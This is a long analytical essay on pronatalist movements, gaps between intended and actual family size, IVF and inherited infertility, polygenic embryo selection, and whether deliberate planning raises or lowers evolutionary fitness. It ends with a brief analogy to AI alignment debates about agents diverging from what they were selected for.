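Judging whether pronatalists' efforts work requires separating births that only happen earlier from births that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose 1,000 couples in a town have a baby every year. The council pays a bonus for babies born in 2027 and 2028, and one in ten of the couples planning a baby for the following year has it a year early.

| Year | Births without the bonus | Births with the bonus |
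|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2028 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2029 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,000 |

In 2027 the council could announce that births had risen by 10%, but by the end of 2029 nobody would have had an extra child. The total fertility rate would rise and fall with yearly births, but completed fertility would not change.

The American savings accounts have such a deadline. A couple who plan to have a child early in 2029 would gain $1,000 by having it in 2028, though the sum is probably too small to change many couples' plans.

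The same problem affects reports of falling birth rates. NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) reports that births per 1,000 American women of childbearing age fell by 1% in 2025, to a record low. The rate fell by 6% among women aged 20 to 24 and by 7% among teenagers, but rose among women between 30 and 45. Some younger women may only be delaying births, though the simulations described earlier suggest that those who wait long will not have all the children they postponed.

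These numbers also don't show that Trump's policies failed. Most babies born in 2025 were conceived before he had been in office for three months, and babies conceived after the savings accounts became law would usually be born in the spring of 2026 or later.

### Trying to persuade people

The Collinses deliberately provoke people. Malcolm told the BBC that nobody engages with them unless they say something outrageous. This has made them famous, but it probably hasn't led anyone to have a child. About 80% of their YouTube viewers are men, and Bellafiore found press coverage of NatalCon uniformly hostile. Patrick T. Brown doubts that such provocation changes politics.

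Pronatalist arguments seem to influence some people. A mother from Texas told Mother Jones that NatalCon had helped her see the significance of starting a family, because it meant leaving a legacy. But she already had a child and had chosen to attend the conference.

The conference is also far too small to affect the national birth rate directly. If each of the 200 people at the 2025 meeting had five extra children, they would add 1,000 births over many years, in a country with 3.6 million births a year. Pronatalists can raise the birth rate noticeably only if they get many other people to have more children.

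The Institute for Family Studies believes celebrities could help raise birth rates. Its researchers asked Americans which public figure they most admired and looked up how many children that person had. People who admired someone with more children wanted larger families, and the link was clearer among women. The researchers controlled for income, education, age and several other factors, but apparently not for religion. A devout woman may well want four children and admire a devout singer who has five without the singer having influenced her. The survey also didn't measure how many children people went on to have.

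### Paying people and restricting their choices

Pakaluk thinks baby bonuses, tax credits and subsidies raise the birth rate a little, but that the increase is mostly temporary. We would expect this if parents mainly responded by having children earlier. NatalCon went further, claiming on its website that governments had tried tax incentives, subsidised childcare and propaganda, and that nothing had worked. In *Catholic perspectives set to weigh in at upcoming natalism conference*, Dolan told Catholic News Agency that crude cash incentives are less likely to work than reforms.

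In 2024 every member of the OECD except Israel had a fertility rate below replacement. The OECD is a group of 38 mostly rich countries, including Hungary, which offers tax exemptions, and Norway, Sweden and Finland, which support parents generously. South Korea's rate was below one child per woman. No package has been enough to restore replacement fertility in the countries below it. But these comparisons don't show that the packages had no effect, because a country with a low birth rate might have had an even lower one without its subsidies, and governments often introduce subsidies because births are falling.

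Even a policy that works can be expensive, because the government also pays for babies who would have been born anyway. If it pays a bonus b for every birth and this raises the number of births by a fraction g, then

cost per extra birth = b × (1 + g)/g

Suppose, for illustration, that a $1,000 bonus raised births by 1%. Each additional child would cost the government about $101,000. A $5,000 bonus with the same effect would cost about $505,000 per additional child. A bonus that looks cheap can therefore be a poor way to raise births if its effect is small. If it only led parents to have children earlier, it would produce no additional births in the long run. Parents who would have had the child anyway still benefit from the money, which may be a good enough reason to pay it.

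The law professor Michelle Oberman argues that American pronatalism has mostly taken a different approach, making it harder for people to avoid having children. In her abstract, which Solum (2026) posted in *Oberman on the Pronatalist Problem*, she says the movement undermines trust in hormonal contraception and uses its influence in Washington to reduce access to it. She predicts that this will not raise birth rates. Her description fits parts of the religious camp better than the Collinses, who support the right to abortion.

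Romania tried something similar when it banned most abortions from 1967. Births rose sharply for a short time, then fell quickly. Malcolm Collins cites this as a warning because he thinks such bans lower the status of parenthood. A simpler explanation is that Romanians still wanted small families and found other ways to avoid births.

Births initially rose when people lost a means of avoiding them, so at least some people had been using it to have fewer children. Similarly, the sociologist Karen Benjamin Guzzo attributes part of the recent decline in births in the United States to the country's success in reducing teenage and unintended births.

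Birth rates can rise for years without a government setting out to raise them, as they did in the United States during the baby boom in the middle of the 20th century. The journalist Derek Thompson credits safer childbirth, household machines, cheap homes and rising incomes, which made it easier to be a parent. If he is right, people already wanted more children and had them when it became easier, and the culture changed afterwards. This would also help explain why pronatalists as different as Katie Miller and the Collinses complain about the burden of car seats.

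### Families that leave it to God

Pakaluk believes religious communities may be key to raising birth rates. Their birth rates are higher than any that a government programme has recently produced in the rich world.

| Group | Children per woman | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Haredi (strictly Orthodox) women in Israel | 6.5 | 2021–2023 |
| All Jewish women in Israel | 3.08 | 2025, preliminary |
| Muslim women in Israel | 2.76 | 2025, preliminary |
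| Jewish women in Israel who are not Haredi | about 2.5 | 2020–2022 |
| All women in the United States | 1.6 | 2024 |

Like Haredi Jews, the Amish have very large families. These traditional Protestant communities in North America generally disapprove of contraception. Quiverfull couples go further and reject family planning, including methods that rely only on timing, because they believe God should decide how many children they have.

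It isn't obvious whether such families are examples of successful planning. A Quiverfull couple with eight children can give reasons for having them, but those are reasons to stop deciding about each child. The couple might also have had eight if they had never thought about the matter or used contraception, and by that comparison planning has added nothing. They have many children because, unlike their neighbours, they don't plan to stop at two.

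The answer changes if we ask what an unreflective person would do in a society where nearly everyone uses contraception. Such a person would probably use it too, out of habit, and have about two children. A couple who grew up in that society and later joined the Quiverfull movement deliberately gave up contraception. If they have eight children, that decision could account for six of them, even though they left the individual births to chance or to God.

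A woman who grew up Amish or Haredi, by contrast, can have a large family without reasoning her way to it, because early marriage and many children are already the custom around her. Her community's values still matter a great deal, but they may work more through habit and social expectations than through her own planning. She may also plan within the rules, for example when a Haredi couple ask a rabbi whether they may use contraception after a difficult birth. Researchers could test how much deliberation matters in these groups by comparing converts with people who grew up in them, or by checking whether the members who think hardest about family size have more children than the others.

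Non-Haredi Jewish women in Israel may be the more revealing case, because contraception is common among them and few leave the number of children entirely to God. They still have about 2.5 children each, well above replacement and about 0.9 more than American women. Some of them are religious, so the average for secular women is presumably lower, but the group shows that people can control their fertility and still choose to have more than two children.

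Yenor and Menussi explain this differently. Yenor points out that Israelis raise families in flats, while Americans tend to think children need a house in the suburbs, and he takes this as a sign that duty outweighs convenience. Menussi thinks Israeli parents are pursuing happiness. Neither offered data that could show which explanation is right, and many parents probably feel both motives. If duty is the main reason, the number of children people have should change little when housing or childcare becomes more expensive, whereas costs should matter more if the main reason is happiness. Both explanations fit the amplifier view, since in either case people plan for families they already value.

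The Collinses are the clearest example of people acting on pronatalist values through planning. Simone can conceive only with IVF, so the couple had to decide to have each child and schedule treatment at a clinic. Without planning they would have had no children, whereas a Quiverfull couple who left family size to God might have eight.

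## If people had exactly the children they planned, would there be more or fewer?

If everyone had exactly the children they planned, a country's birth rate could rise or fall. Couples who go to an IVF clinic would have more children, and couples whose contraception fails might have fewer. The overall effect depends on how many people now have more or fewer children than they planned, and by how much.

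### From intentions to births

To explain why birth rates differ from the number of children people say they want, the demographer Bongaarts (1998), in *Fertility and reproductive preferences in post-transitional societies*, started from the number they intend and multiplied it by six factors:

total fertility rate = intended family size × F(unwanted) × F(replacement) × F(sex) × F(timing) × F(infertility) × F(competing)

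A factor above 1 means people have more children than they intend, and a factor below 1 means they have fewer. The values in the table are invented but are roughly what one might expect in a rich country.

| Factor | Why births differ from intentions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted births | People who already have all the children they want have another | 1.10 |
| Replacement | Parents have another child after one dies | 1 |
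| Sex preference | Parents go past their intended number in the hope of a son or a daughter | 1 |
| Timing | People are having children later, so some births move from this year to later years | 0.90 |
| Infertility | People cannot conceive or carry a pregnancy | 0.93 |
| Competing aims | People give up a child for work, study or leisure, or because they lack money or a partner | 0.80 |

Sex preference can raise the number of children noticeably above the number intended. Suppose every couple intends to have two children, but those with two daughters have a third in the hope of a son. About a quarter of couples start with two daughters, so the average is 2.25 children and the factor for sex preference is 2.25/2, or 1.125.

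Delaying births has the opposite effect to the baby bonus. If the average age at which people have children rises by a tenth of a year every year, about a tenth of each year's births shift to later years, which gives a factor of 0.90. Bongaarts pointed out that this lowers the birth rate only while the average age keeps rising, so the low rates of the 1990s might not be permanent. But rates in rich countries were still low in 2024.

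If people intend to have 2.2 children on average, the total fertility rate in the example is

2.2 × 1.10 × 1 × 1 × 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.80 ≈ 1.62

Perfect contraception alone would lower this rate to 1.47, and a cure for infertility alone would raise it to 1.74. With both, the rate would be 1.58, so the two effects nearly cancel. In practice, contraception has had the larger effect, because it is cheap and reliable while IVF recovers only a few births per 100 women.

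If nothing competed with having children either, the rate would rise to 1.98. The rest of the gap to 2.2 is due to timing.

### Is a competing aim a failed plan?

In the example, perfect planning leads to slightly fewer births if competing aims count as part of people's plans, and to many more if they count as obstacles to those plans. Each description fits some people. Two women might each plan at 22 to have two children but have only one at 40. One has decided she would rather run a business than have a second child. The other still wants a second child but cannot afford a flat with another bedroom.

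The first woman's plan changed, and she got what she wanted. The second would say that she has fewer children than she wants, and she would have had another if rents had been lower. But someone who never planned might have had a second child in the same small flat, so both missing children count as effects of planning on fitness.

Some evidence suggests that the second woman's situation is common. Spéder and Bálint found in *Heterogeneity in realization of short-term fertility intentions across Europe* that Europeans are more likely to have the children they intend to have soon where jobs are stable, inflation is low and the welfare state is strong. These countries differ in other ways too, but people who had lost interest in children would have little reason to respond to inflation.

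### The shortfall in Europe and the United States

In 19 European countries and the United States, demographers compared the number of children that women aged 20 to 24 intended to have with the number that women born in the same years had by about age 40. The data on intentions came mostly from surveys in the 1990s. In every country, women had fewer children than they had intended. Austrian women intended to have 1.95 on average and had 1.67. In Italy, Spain and Greece, the gap was more than 0.6 children per woman.

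Much of the southern gap seems to come from women who had no children. About 22% of the Spanish and Italian women remained childless, about 20 percentage points more than had intended to. If each of these extra childless women had wanted two children, they would account for about 0.4 of the gap of 0.6 children per woman.

The gap between intended and actual family size was smallest in France and the United States, even though American parents get much less help from the government than French ones. The American gap was probably small because many people, including teenage mothers, had more children than they intended, which offset the shortfall among others. A small gap therefore doesn't show that people are good at carrying out their plans.

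Highly educated women usually fell furthest short of the number of children they had intended. In Spain and Switzerland they had about 0.9 fewer than intended, compared with 0.3 fewer among the least educated. The comparison is slightly unfair because it uses intentions at ages 25 to 29, when many less educated women already had children and so could more easily predict how many they would have.

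### UNFPA's survey

*The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), a report by UNFPA, the United Nations agency for reproductive health, presents a more recent survey that also covers poorer countries. In late 2024, UNFPA and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 14,256 adults online in 14 countries that together contain more than 37% of the world's population. The countries ranged from South Korea, with its very low birth rate, to Nigeria. In every country, people most often wanted two children.

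The table compares the number of children people considered ideal with the number younger adults expected to have and the number people over 50 had.

| Group | Fewer than ideal | Ideal number | More than ideal | Did not know or say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of reproductive age | 11% | 37% | 7% | 45% |
| People aged 50 and over | 31% | 38% | 12% | 19% |

To turn these percentages into births, we need to know how far people were from their ideal. If everyone who missed it did so by one child, meeting all the ideals of the older group would add 0.31 − 0.12 = 0.19 children per person. The total would stay the same only if people with too many children missed their ideal by about 2.6 times as much, on average, as people with too few. That is possible, since someone who wants two children can have at most two too few but could have five or six too many.

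In its press release, UNFPA (2025) combined the two groups and reported that 40% of people over 50 had failed to have the number of children they wanted. Readers could easily think that 40% had too few. UNFPA's director added that the issue is "lack of choice, not desire", and the survey answers mostly support this. About 10,000 people who had or wanted children were asked why they might have fewer than they wanted, and they could give several reasons. Money was named by 39%, unemployment or insecure work by 21%, housing by 19%, and infertility by only 12%. But 13% said that they had changed their minds, and 13% said that their partner wanted fewer children.

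Population Connection, which campaigns for slower population growth, objects in *The “real fertility crisis”* to the emphasis on children people wanted but didn't have. It thinks UNFPA and the press distracted people from unintended pregnancy, which it considers the more serious problem. Unintended pregnancy was more common in the survey. About 32% of respondents said that they or a partner had experienced one, while 23% had at some time wanted a child but felt unable to have one. Almost 13% had experienced both.

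### How many births are unwanted?

An unintended pregnancy does not always increase the number of children a woman has. *Abortion and mental health outcomes* cites estimates that 48% of pregnancies worldwide are unintended and that 61% of those end in abortion. At most 19% of all pregnancies therefore lead to an unintended birth. Many of these births are mistimed rather than unwanted, meaning the woman wanted a child, but later. If she then has one fewer child in her thirties, her total number of children stays the same.

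N-IUSSP's *Fertility preferences and reproductive outcomes in the developing world* reports that in developing countries where people want two or three children, 59% of pregnancies are unplanned. Out of every 100 pregnancies, 12 lead to mistimed births, 16 to unwanted births and 30 to abortions. If the 41 planned pregnancies all end in births, there are 69 births, of which 53 are wanted either then or later. The factor for unwanted births is then 69/53, or about 1.3, far higher than the 1.10 in the example above.

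Where people want large families, only about 10% of pregnancies are unplanned. A woman who wants eight children spends most of her fertile years having them, whereas one who wants two may have to avoid pregnancy for 20 years or more. So as people want fewer children, they need to plan better just to avoid having more unwanted ones.

If people had exactly the children they planned, fertility would fall in Ethiopia and rise in Italy, narrowing the gap between the two countries. *Unintended Pregnancy and Associated Factors among Pregnant Women Attending Antenatal Care* gives Ethiopia's total fertility rate as 4.6 and its wanted fertility rate as 3.6, so without unwanted births Ethiopian women would have had one child fewer on average. Italian women would have had over 0.6 more children on average if they had carried out the intentions of their early twenties.

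The Ethiopian number probably overstates the fall, because a wanted fertility rate excludes unwanted births but does not add births that people wanted and never had. Casterline and Han found in *Unrealized fertility* that people in most societies, including those outside the West, frequently have fewer children than they want. In UNFPA's survey, 14% of Nigerians and 12% of South Koreans named infertility as a reason for having fewer children than they wanted. Koreans were much more likely to mention money (58% against 32%). However, UNFPA questioned only 528 Nigerians, all online and disproportionately from cities, so we can learn little from the survey about the villages where large families are most common.

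Most births can be intended even where birth rates are high. *Incidence of induced abortion in Malawi, 2015* reports that 39% of pregnancies in the country that year led to intended births and 30% to unintended ones. Even if every unintended birth had been unwanted rather than mistimed, preventing them all would have lowered births by a little over two-fifths.

### Do people want what they say they want?

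A single 21-year-old who tells an interviewer she wants two children may be describing what she considers a normal family rather than a plan. She probably hasn't thought about who would look after the second child, or what she would give up for it. If she has one child at 38 and is content, the survey will still record a shortfall. Intentions predict a generation's average number of children better than they predict the number a particular woman will have, because some of the individual errors cancel out.

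People are also reluctant to describe a child they already have as unwanted. UNFPA interviewed Anita Devi, a 42-year-old woman in the Indian state of Bihar who had hoped for one or two children. She had six, because her husband and mother-in-law wanted more, especially a son. She now says she is happy with her family. A survey might count four of her children as unwanted, or none of them, depending on the wording of the question.

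"Abortion and mental health outcomes" points out that researchers usually ask afterwards whether a pregnancy was intended and sort the answers into two categories. This omits women who were unsure and treats unplanned pregnancies as unwanted. Some couples stop using contraception without quite deciding to have a baby, and are pleased when they have one.

If young people overstate how many children they want, and parents understate how many of their children were unwanted, both errors lead us to overestimate the birth rate under perfect planning. The gap of 0.6 in southern Europe is large enough that some of it is probably real. I am less confident about the smaller gaps elsewhere.

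### The plan itself

Comparing how many children people have with how many they planned also leaves out the largest effect planning can have. If a couple plan two children and have two, there is no gap, but without contraception they might have had six. In 1960 the average Indian woman had nearly six children, and fewer than one in four women used contraception. Today the average is about two. This fall of almost four children per woman is several times larger than any of the gaps above.

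N-IUSSP's *Fertility transitions in the Global South* describes a continuing dispute about what causes fertility to decline. The conventional explanation is that people want fewer children as schooling and other costs rise and children become less useful as workers. Another possibility is that many people already wanted smaller families but had no reliable way to limit births.

Anita Devi's family offers an example of each. Her mother-in-law, Saraswati, had five sons by age 30. She didn't know how to prevent a pregnancy, and says she would have fewer children if she could live her life again. Anita's daughter Pooja, who is 26 and went to university, used contraception for three years after her first child. She and her husband have decided to stop at two children so they can afford to educate them well. Planning means fewer births in both cases, but contraception would have let Saraswati act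 on a wish she already had, while Pooja uses it to pursue a plan that her grandmother's neighbours would have found strange.

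## Do these choices raise fitness over several generations?

Pooja's small family could still leave more descendants if each of her two well-educated children had more children than a poorer child from a larger family would have had. An IVF birth adds less to fitness if the child inherits the parents' infertility. Counting children therefore gives only a first estimate of fitness.

### Fewer children with more spent on each

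A couple's grandchildren depend on two numbers:

grandchildren = number of children × average number of children each of them has

A couple who have two children instead of four will have as many grandchildren only if each of the two has twice as many children as each of the four would have had. This is easiest to imagine where many children die young or are too poor to marry. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* follows three generations of Finnish families through church registers from the 18th and 19th centuries and reports evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and their later success.

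Some people think the trade-off still works this way. The woman who argued on LessWrong that some people maximize their fitness, and later withdrew the claim, said that waiting for a better partner or improving one's circumstances before having children can be a way of seeking descendants. She mentioned Dutch families who have been rich for 400 years and suggested that wealthy parents of one or two children may be betting on a small chance of many descendants. Another commenter asked whether happier and wealthier children actually have more offspring.

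Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, had the data to answer this question for Sweden. They started with 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and used national registers to trace their descendants up to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children these people's parents had and the occupation of the head of the household.

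Small families helped children get ahead. People from families of one or two children had better school marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more than people from families of seven or more. The difference in school marks was a third of a standard deviation, after allowing for the parents' occupation and several other factors. The advantage was largest in already well-off families, and some of it remained among the parents' great-grandchildren.

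But these better-placed descendants did not have more children. Beyond the first generation, coming from a small or high-status family made no difference to survival or marriage. The great-grandchildren of high-status parents had had fewer children by 2009, mainly because each generation had started its family later, which meant many of the great-grandchildren were still young.

Goodman and colleagues then estimated each person's fitness by adding up, over all their living descendants,

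relatedness × expected number of future children

For example, a woman's two childless grandchildren, each expected to have 1.9 children, would add 2 × 1/4 × 1.9, or 0.95, to her estimated fitness. A son of 70 would add almost nothing, because his contribution is already counted through his own children. Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had, even for the largest families. If moderately small families were best in the long run, it would have risen and then fallen. Estimated fitness had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of children and 0.97 with the number of grandchildren. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have maximised their descendants.

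The study does not prove that any particular couple would have raised their fitness by having another child. Parents of large families may have been healthier or fonder of children than other parents, and if their children took after them, this could hide some of the harm of growing up in a crowded home. But the hidden harm would have to be very large for two children to leave as many descendants as four. Sweden also has a generous welfare state, and the estimate leaves out help to nieces and nephews. I still think the study is fairly strong evidence that people in rich countries who choose small families have fewer descendants, not just fewer children.

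One explanation Goodman and colleagues discuss is that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to lead to more surviving children. Parents who limit their families to give each child a better start would then be pursuing a proxy for fitness, and succeeding at it, since they get the successful children they planned for.

### Late births in a shrinking population

Starting a family later has a less obvious effect. If everyone in a lineage has n children, each generation is expected to carry n/2 times as many copies of one ancestor's gene as the one before, because a child inherits a given copy with probability 1/2.

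| Children per person | Copies after 100 years, generations of 25 years | Copies after 100 years, generations of 33 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

In a growing population, a lineage with early births grows faster than one with late births. With 1.6 children per woman, both lineages shrink, but the one with early births shrinks faster because its generations are shorter. Goodman and colleagues make the same point about the Swedish families they studied, where low-status lineages had shorter generations but not higher estimated fitness.

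When a woman has her child at 34 instead of 31 because IVF is available, the delay lowers her fitness only if she ends up with fewer children.

### Can IVF pass on infertility?

IVF lets couples who are infertile for genetic reasons have children, who may inherit the problem. Hanevik, Hessen and colleagues (2016), in *Can IVF influence human evolution?*, describe IVF as "circumventing selection at the most fundamental level". BioEdge's *Is IVF changing the course of human evolution?* more bluntly calls this selection for infertility.

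*IVF and human evolution* (Hanevik and Hessen, 2022), a longer review by two of the same researchers, goes through the steps at which IVF changes what gets selected. After sex, sperm have to swim through the uterus and a fallopian tube, find the egg and get into it. In ICSI, an embryologist injects a sperm into the egg, so even one that hardly moves can succeed, and a man may need only a few hundred of them. IVF also exposes eggs and embryos to new hazards, such as handling with pipettes, freezing and thawing. Selection then continues as usual during pregnancy, because IVF pregnancies appear to miscarry at the same rate and for the same reasons as others. The review suggests this later selection may be why some of the worst outcomes people feared for IVF children have not appeared.

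Infertility is most clearly inherited from father to son. Some men produce few sperm because a piece of their Y chromosome is missing. A son gets his Y chromosome from his father, so men who have children through ICSI can pass the deletion on to every son. Two common causes of infertility in women, polycystic ovary syndrome and endometriosis, are also partly heritable.

Doctors had to wait for the first ICSI boys to grow up before they could check whether they had inherited their fathers' infertility. According to a commentary from the fertility charity Progress Educational Trust, these sons would logically be expected to be about as infertile as their fathers and might need ICSI themselves. *Semen quality of young adult ICSI offspring*, by Belva and colleagues in Brussels, compared 54 men aged 18 to 22, whose fathers had needed ICSI because of their own infertility, with 57 men conceived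 without treatment. The ICSI men were about four times as likely to have a total sperm count below 39 million, roughly the bottom of the normal range. Because the study included so few men, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 11.3 times.

However, the fathers with the lowest counts did not tend to have the sons with the lowest counts; the correlation was weak and slightly negative. This is surprising if the sons simply inherited their fathers' condition, but it does not rule out inheritance. All the fathers had poor sperm, so their counts varied little, and each son gave only one sample. The fathers' poor sperm may also have had different causes, only some of them genetic.

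An Australian group got more reassuring results. *The longer-term effects of IVF on offspring from childhood to adolescence* reports that men aged 18 to 25 conceived by IVF or ICSI had sperm counts similar to other men's, with small differences in sperm movement, sperm shape and hormone levels. In Hudson Institute's *Concerns eased over ICSI male infertility*, Dr Catford says that men conceived by ICSI are likely to have reproductive health similar to their peers'. The institute was describing its own study, but the sperm counts support her claim.

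The two results may not conflict. The Brussels fathers had severe infertility, while clinics now use ICSI for many couples in which the man's sperm are normal. *First results from the world's oldest group of ICSI men*, in Focus on Reproduction, reports that ICSI accounts for nearly all IVF in some countries. Most boys conceived by ICSI today are therefore less likely to inherit a fertility problem from their fathers. *Long-term health of children conceived after assisted reproductive technology* found no sign of harm in the limited data on daughters' hormones and egg supply.

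Sperm counts matter for fitness only if they change how many children these men have. Norwegian researchers followed everyone born in the country between 1984 and 2002, and HealthDay's *Being Born Through Fertility Treatments Won't Affect Your Own Pregnancies, Study Finds* (2023) reports that those conceived by assisted reproduction have had fewer children so far than their peers. The oldest were still under 40. IVF parents in the Nordic countries tend to be older and better educated than average, and their children may be starting families late, as their parents did. It will take another ten or fifteen years to tell whether they end up with fewer children.

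The IVF procedure itself could also affect the children. *In vitro fertilization induces reproductive changes in male mouse offspring* reports reproductive changes in male mice conceived through IVF and effects in later generations, and identifies growing embryos in the laboratory as a major cause of poor outcomes. Mice and people differ enough that these findings justify little more than continuing to monitor the reproductive health of men conceived through IVF.

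Inherited infertility reduces how much an IVF birth adds to a parent's fitness, but rarely to zero. Suppose a man can have a son only through ICSI, and that the son can expect one child instead of the usual 1.7. The father still gains a son and an expected grandchild he would not otherwise have had. His wife would pass on more of her genes by using donor sperm. Each grandchild carries a quarter of her genes, so her expected genetic contribution through grandchildren would be 1.7 × 1/4, or 0.43, with a donor's son and only 0.25 with her husband's. Very few couples seem to choose on this basis.

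### Will everyone end up needing IVF?

In *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, Henneberg and Rühli (2026) argue that a few generations of weaker selection are enough to reduce a population's ability to have children, and that this has already begun. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* adds that men who become fathers later pass on more new mutations, and suggests that indiscriminate use of IVF and ICSI may speed up the spread of infertility.

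Contraception could weaken this kind of selection even without IVF. When couples had as many children as they could, those who conceived easily might have had eight and those who conceived slowly four. If both now stop at two, genes for conceiving slowly no longer reduce the number of children a couple has.

This argument seems right about the direction of genetic change, but the speed is uncertain. Birth rates have fallen mostly for other reasons, which makes a slow genetic change hard to detect. Hanevik and Hessen point out that the data on IVF cover one generation at best. They also doubt that IVF will replace sex as the main way of having children, because people who need technical help to reproduce are unlikely to have more children than those who don't. If clinics became unaffordable, selection against infertility would return at once.

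### Choosing among embryos

Clinics already try to choose the embryo most likely to implant. They judge embryos by their appearance and growth, sometimes with the help of software. To the extent this works, it serves the parents' fitness by raising their chance of having a baby.

Polygenic screening, which the Collinses used, instead targets traits such as height, intelligence and the risk of heart disease. Most differences between people in these traits come from thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects in large samples of adults. A laboratory can then read the DNA from a few cells of an embryo and add up the estimated effects of the embryo's variants to get its polygenic score. Embryos from the same couple get different scores because each inherits a different random half of each parent's genes.

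The expected gain from picking the highest score is roughly

gain = e × √(v/2) × standard deviation of the trait

where v is the share of the differences between people that the score explains, and e is how far the best of several random draws tends to lie above the average. We divide v by two because brothers and sisters vary only about half as much in their genes as unrelated people do. The table uses IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and assumes for illustration that the score explains 5% of the differences.

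| Embryos to choose from | e | Expected gain over a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 points |

Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten adds less than one point. These gains also assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, which often doesn't happen. If a couple has five embryos, each with a one in three chance of leading to a birth, and transfers them one at a time from the highest score down until one succeeds, their child will score on average only about one point above the mean of the five. The gain could be even smaller, because some of the differences that scores predict between unrelated people come from the homes they grew up in, and embryos from one couple will share a home.

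A slightly more intelligent son might have slightly more children. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* used test results from military conscription and compared brothers, which removes most differences in family background. Compared with men who had an IQ of 100, those in the lowest category had 0.58 fewer children and those in the highest had 0.14 more. If intelligence caused the difference, moving seven boys from the middle to the highest category would add about one child in total, and raising a boy's IQ by one or three points would add almost none.

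The effect could well be negative for daughters, particularly if parents select for years of education. Highly educated women tend to fall furthest short of their intended family size, and in the Uppsala families more education was associated with later births. The effect would be weak because the selection is weak.

Screening could reduce a couple's descendants overall if it makes them reluctant to use embryos with low scores. A couple who discard two of their five embryos because of low scores lose two chances of a birth in exchange for a point or so of IQ. But avoiding a disease that kills in childhood protects a child's chance of having children. Most parents would also be glad to avoid a disease that begins at 70, though doing so does little for fitness.

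Someone who wanted only to pass on their genes would ignore intelligence and choose the embryo likely to have the most children, but the gain would be small. If a genetic score explained 1% of the differences in family size, and family size had a standard deviation of 1.3 children, choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would give the parent about 0.1 more grandchildren on average. Having another child would add well over one.

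### Will a stronger wish for children spread?

Contraception lets people who don't want children avoid having them, so any genes that influence how much people want children affect family size more than they used to. Natural selection should therefore make genes for wanting children more common.

A woman who argued on LessWrong that humans do pursue fitness accepted that few people currently organise their lives around having descendants, but she blamed the speed of recent change. A hundred years is only three or four generations, and in her view contraception has changed what selection favours, so evolution is now "retraining" us.

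In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell says he thinks evolution produced several overlapping mechanisms that lead people to reproduce, as well as a few people who consciously seek descendants. If the other mechanisms failed too often, the genes of those few would become more common. He suggests that old noble families, who talked about bloodlines, were already doing something like consciously seeking descendants.

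A small example gives an idea of how fast such a change could be. Out of 100 women, suppose 25 have no children, 50 have two and 25 have four. The average is two. But of their 200 children, half come from families of two and half from families of four, so the average child comes from a family of three. If children took after their parents completely, the next generation would have three children each. If only a tenth of the difference is heritable, meaning that children inherit it through their genes, the next generation will have

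2 + 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 2.1

children on average. An increase of 0.1 per generation would take the American rate from 1.6 to replacement in about five generations, or 150 years, if nothing else changed. The fall in Indian birth rates since 1960 was much larger, and far too quick for genes to have caused it. A slow genetic rise could easily disappear behind changes of that size.

The tenth is only an assumption, and data from the Uppsala families suggest it may be too high. After the researchers allowed for occupation and other differences, people whose parents had seven or more children had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people whose parents had one or two. The difference is probably less than a tenth of a child and could be due to chance. But in the 1920s, people often had large families as much because they lacked contraception as because they wanted children. Parents and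 children may be more alike in family size now that people have more control over it.

### Which genes would spread?

Geneticists have found variants associated with having more children or having them earlier. Each has a very small effect, as Hanevik and Hessen note, and some of the strongest are in genes involved in the development of eggs and in the hormone that makes them ripen. These may well work by making it easier to conceive, without increasing anyone's desire to try. The variants also predict family size better in some places than in others. Genes that lead to large families under one set of customs may make no difference under another, so selection would have to start again whenever the customs change.

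Selection could favour worse planning. A commenter on Cannell's post suggests that men who tend to forget condoms may be leaving more children. If so, genes for carelessness could spread instead of genes for wanting a baby. IVF would counteract this by letting people who put off having children recover some of the births they would have lost. Hanevik and Hessen expect weaker selection against genes for having children late where IVF is available.

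Another commenter thinks that if evolution could easily make people want more children, it would have done so long ago, and that the differences between groups today are mostly cultural. Cannell himself says that people have used some form of contraception for thousands of years. But older methods were much less reliable, so selection for wanting children was presumably weaker.

Culture can change a population faster than genes can. Suppose a religious group makes up 1% of a country, its women have 6.5 children each, as Haredi women in Israel do, and 90% of the children stay in the group. Other women have 1.6 children each. After four generations, the group would be a majority. But if its women had only two children each from the second generation on, it would make up about 5% of the population. The projection depends almost entirely on whether later generations keep having large families,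 and their genes do little to ensure that they will.

The founders' genes would spread in either case, and children who left the group would take them along. These would be whatever genes the founders had, not necessarily genes for wanting children.

Several generations of selection might produce people who want children more than we do. As a commenter told the woman on LessWrong, this would not make people fitness maximizers today, when by her own account only a small minority put descendants first. Those future people would not necessarily care about their genes either. If a stronger longing for a baby spreads, infertile couples in 2200 might be even more eager to adopt than they are now.

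## Does planning itself lead agents away from what they were selected for?

Planning has given some people more descendants, such as couples who conceive through IVF, and others fewer, such as parents who stop at two children so that each gets a good education. According to the divergence view, planning leads to fewer descendants by default, and the IVF couples are exceptions. According to the amplifier view, planning simply gave both groups more of what they already wanted. There are good arguments for both, and the two views are compatible.

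### Cheaper ways to get the same reward

People can usually get what they want in several ways. Someone acting on impulse takes the first one available, while someone who plans compares how much time, effort and money each would take. Pregnancy and twenty years of childcare are among the most demanding things a person can take on, so a planner who wants sex, status or company will often find that the least demanding way to get it doesn't involve having children. Planning can lower fitness in this way even if nobody wants fewer descendants.

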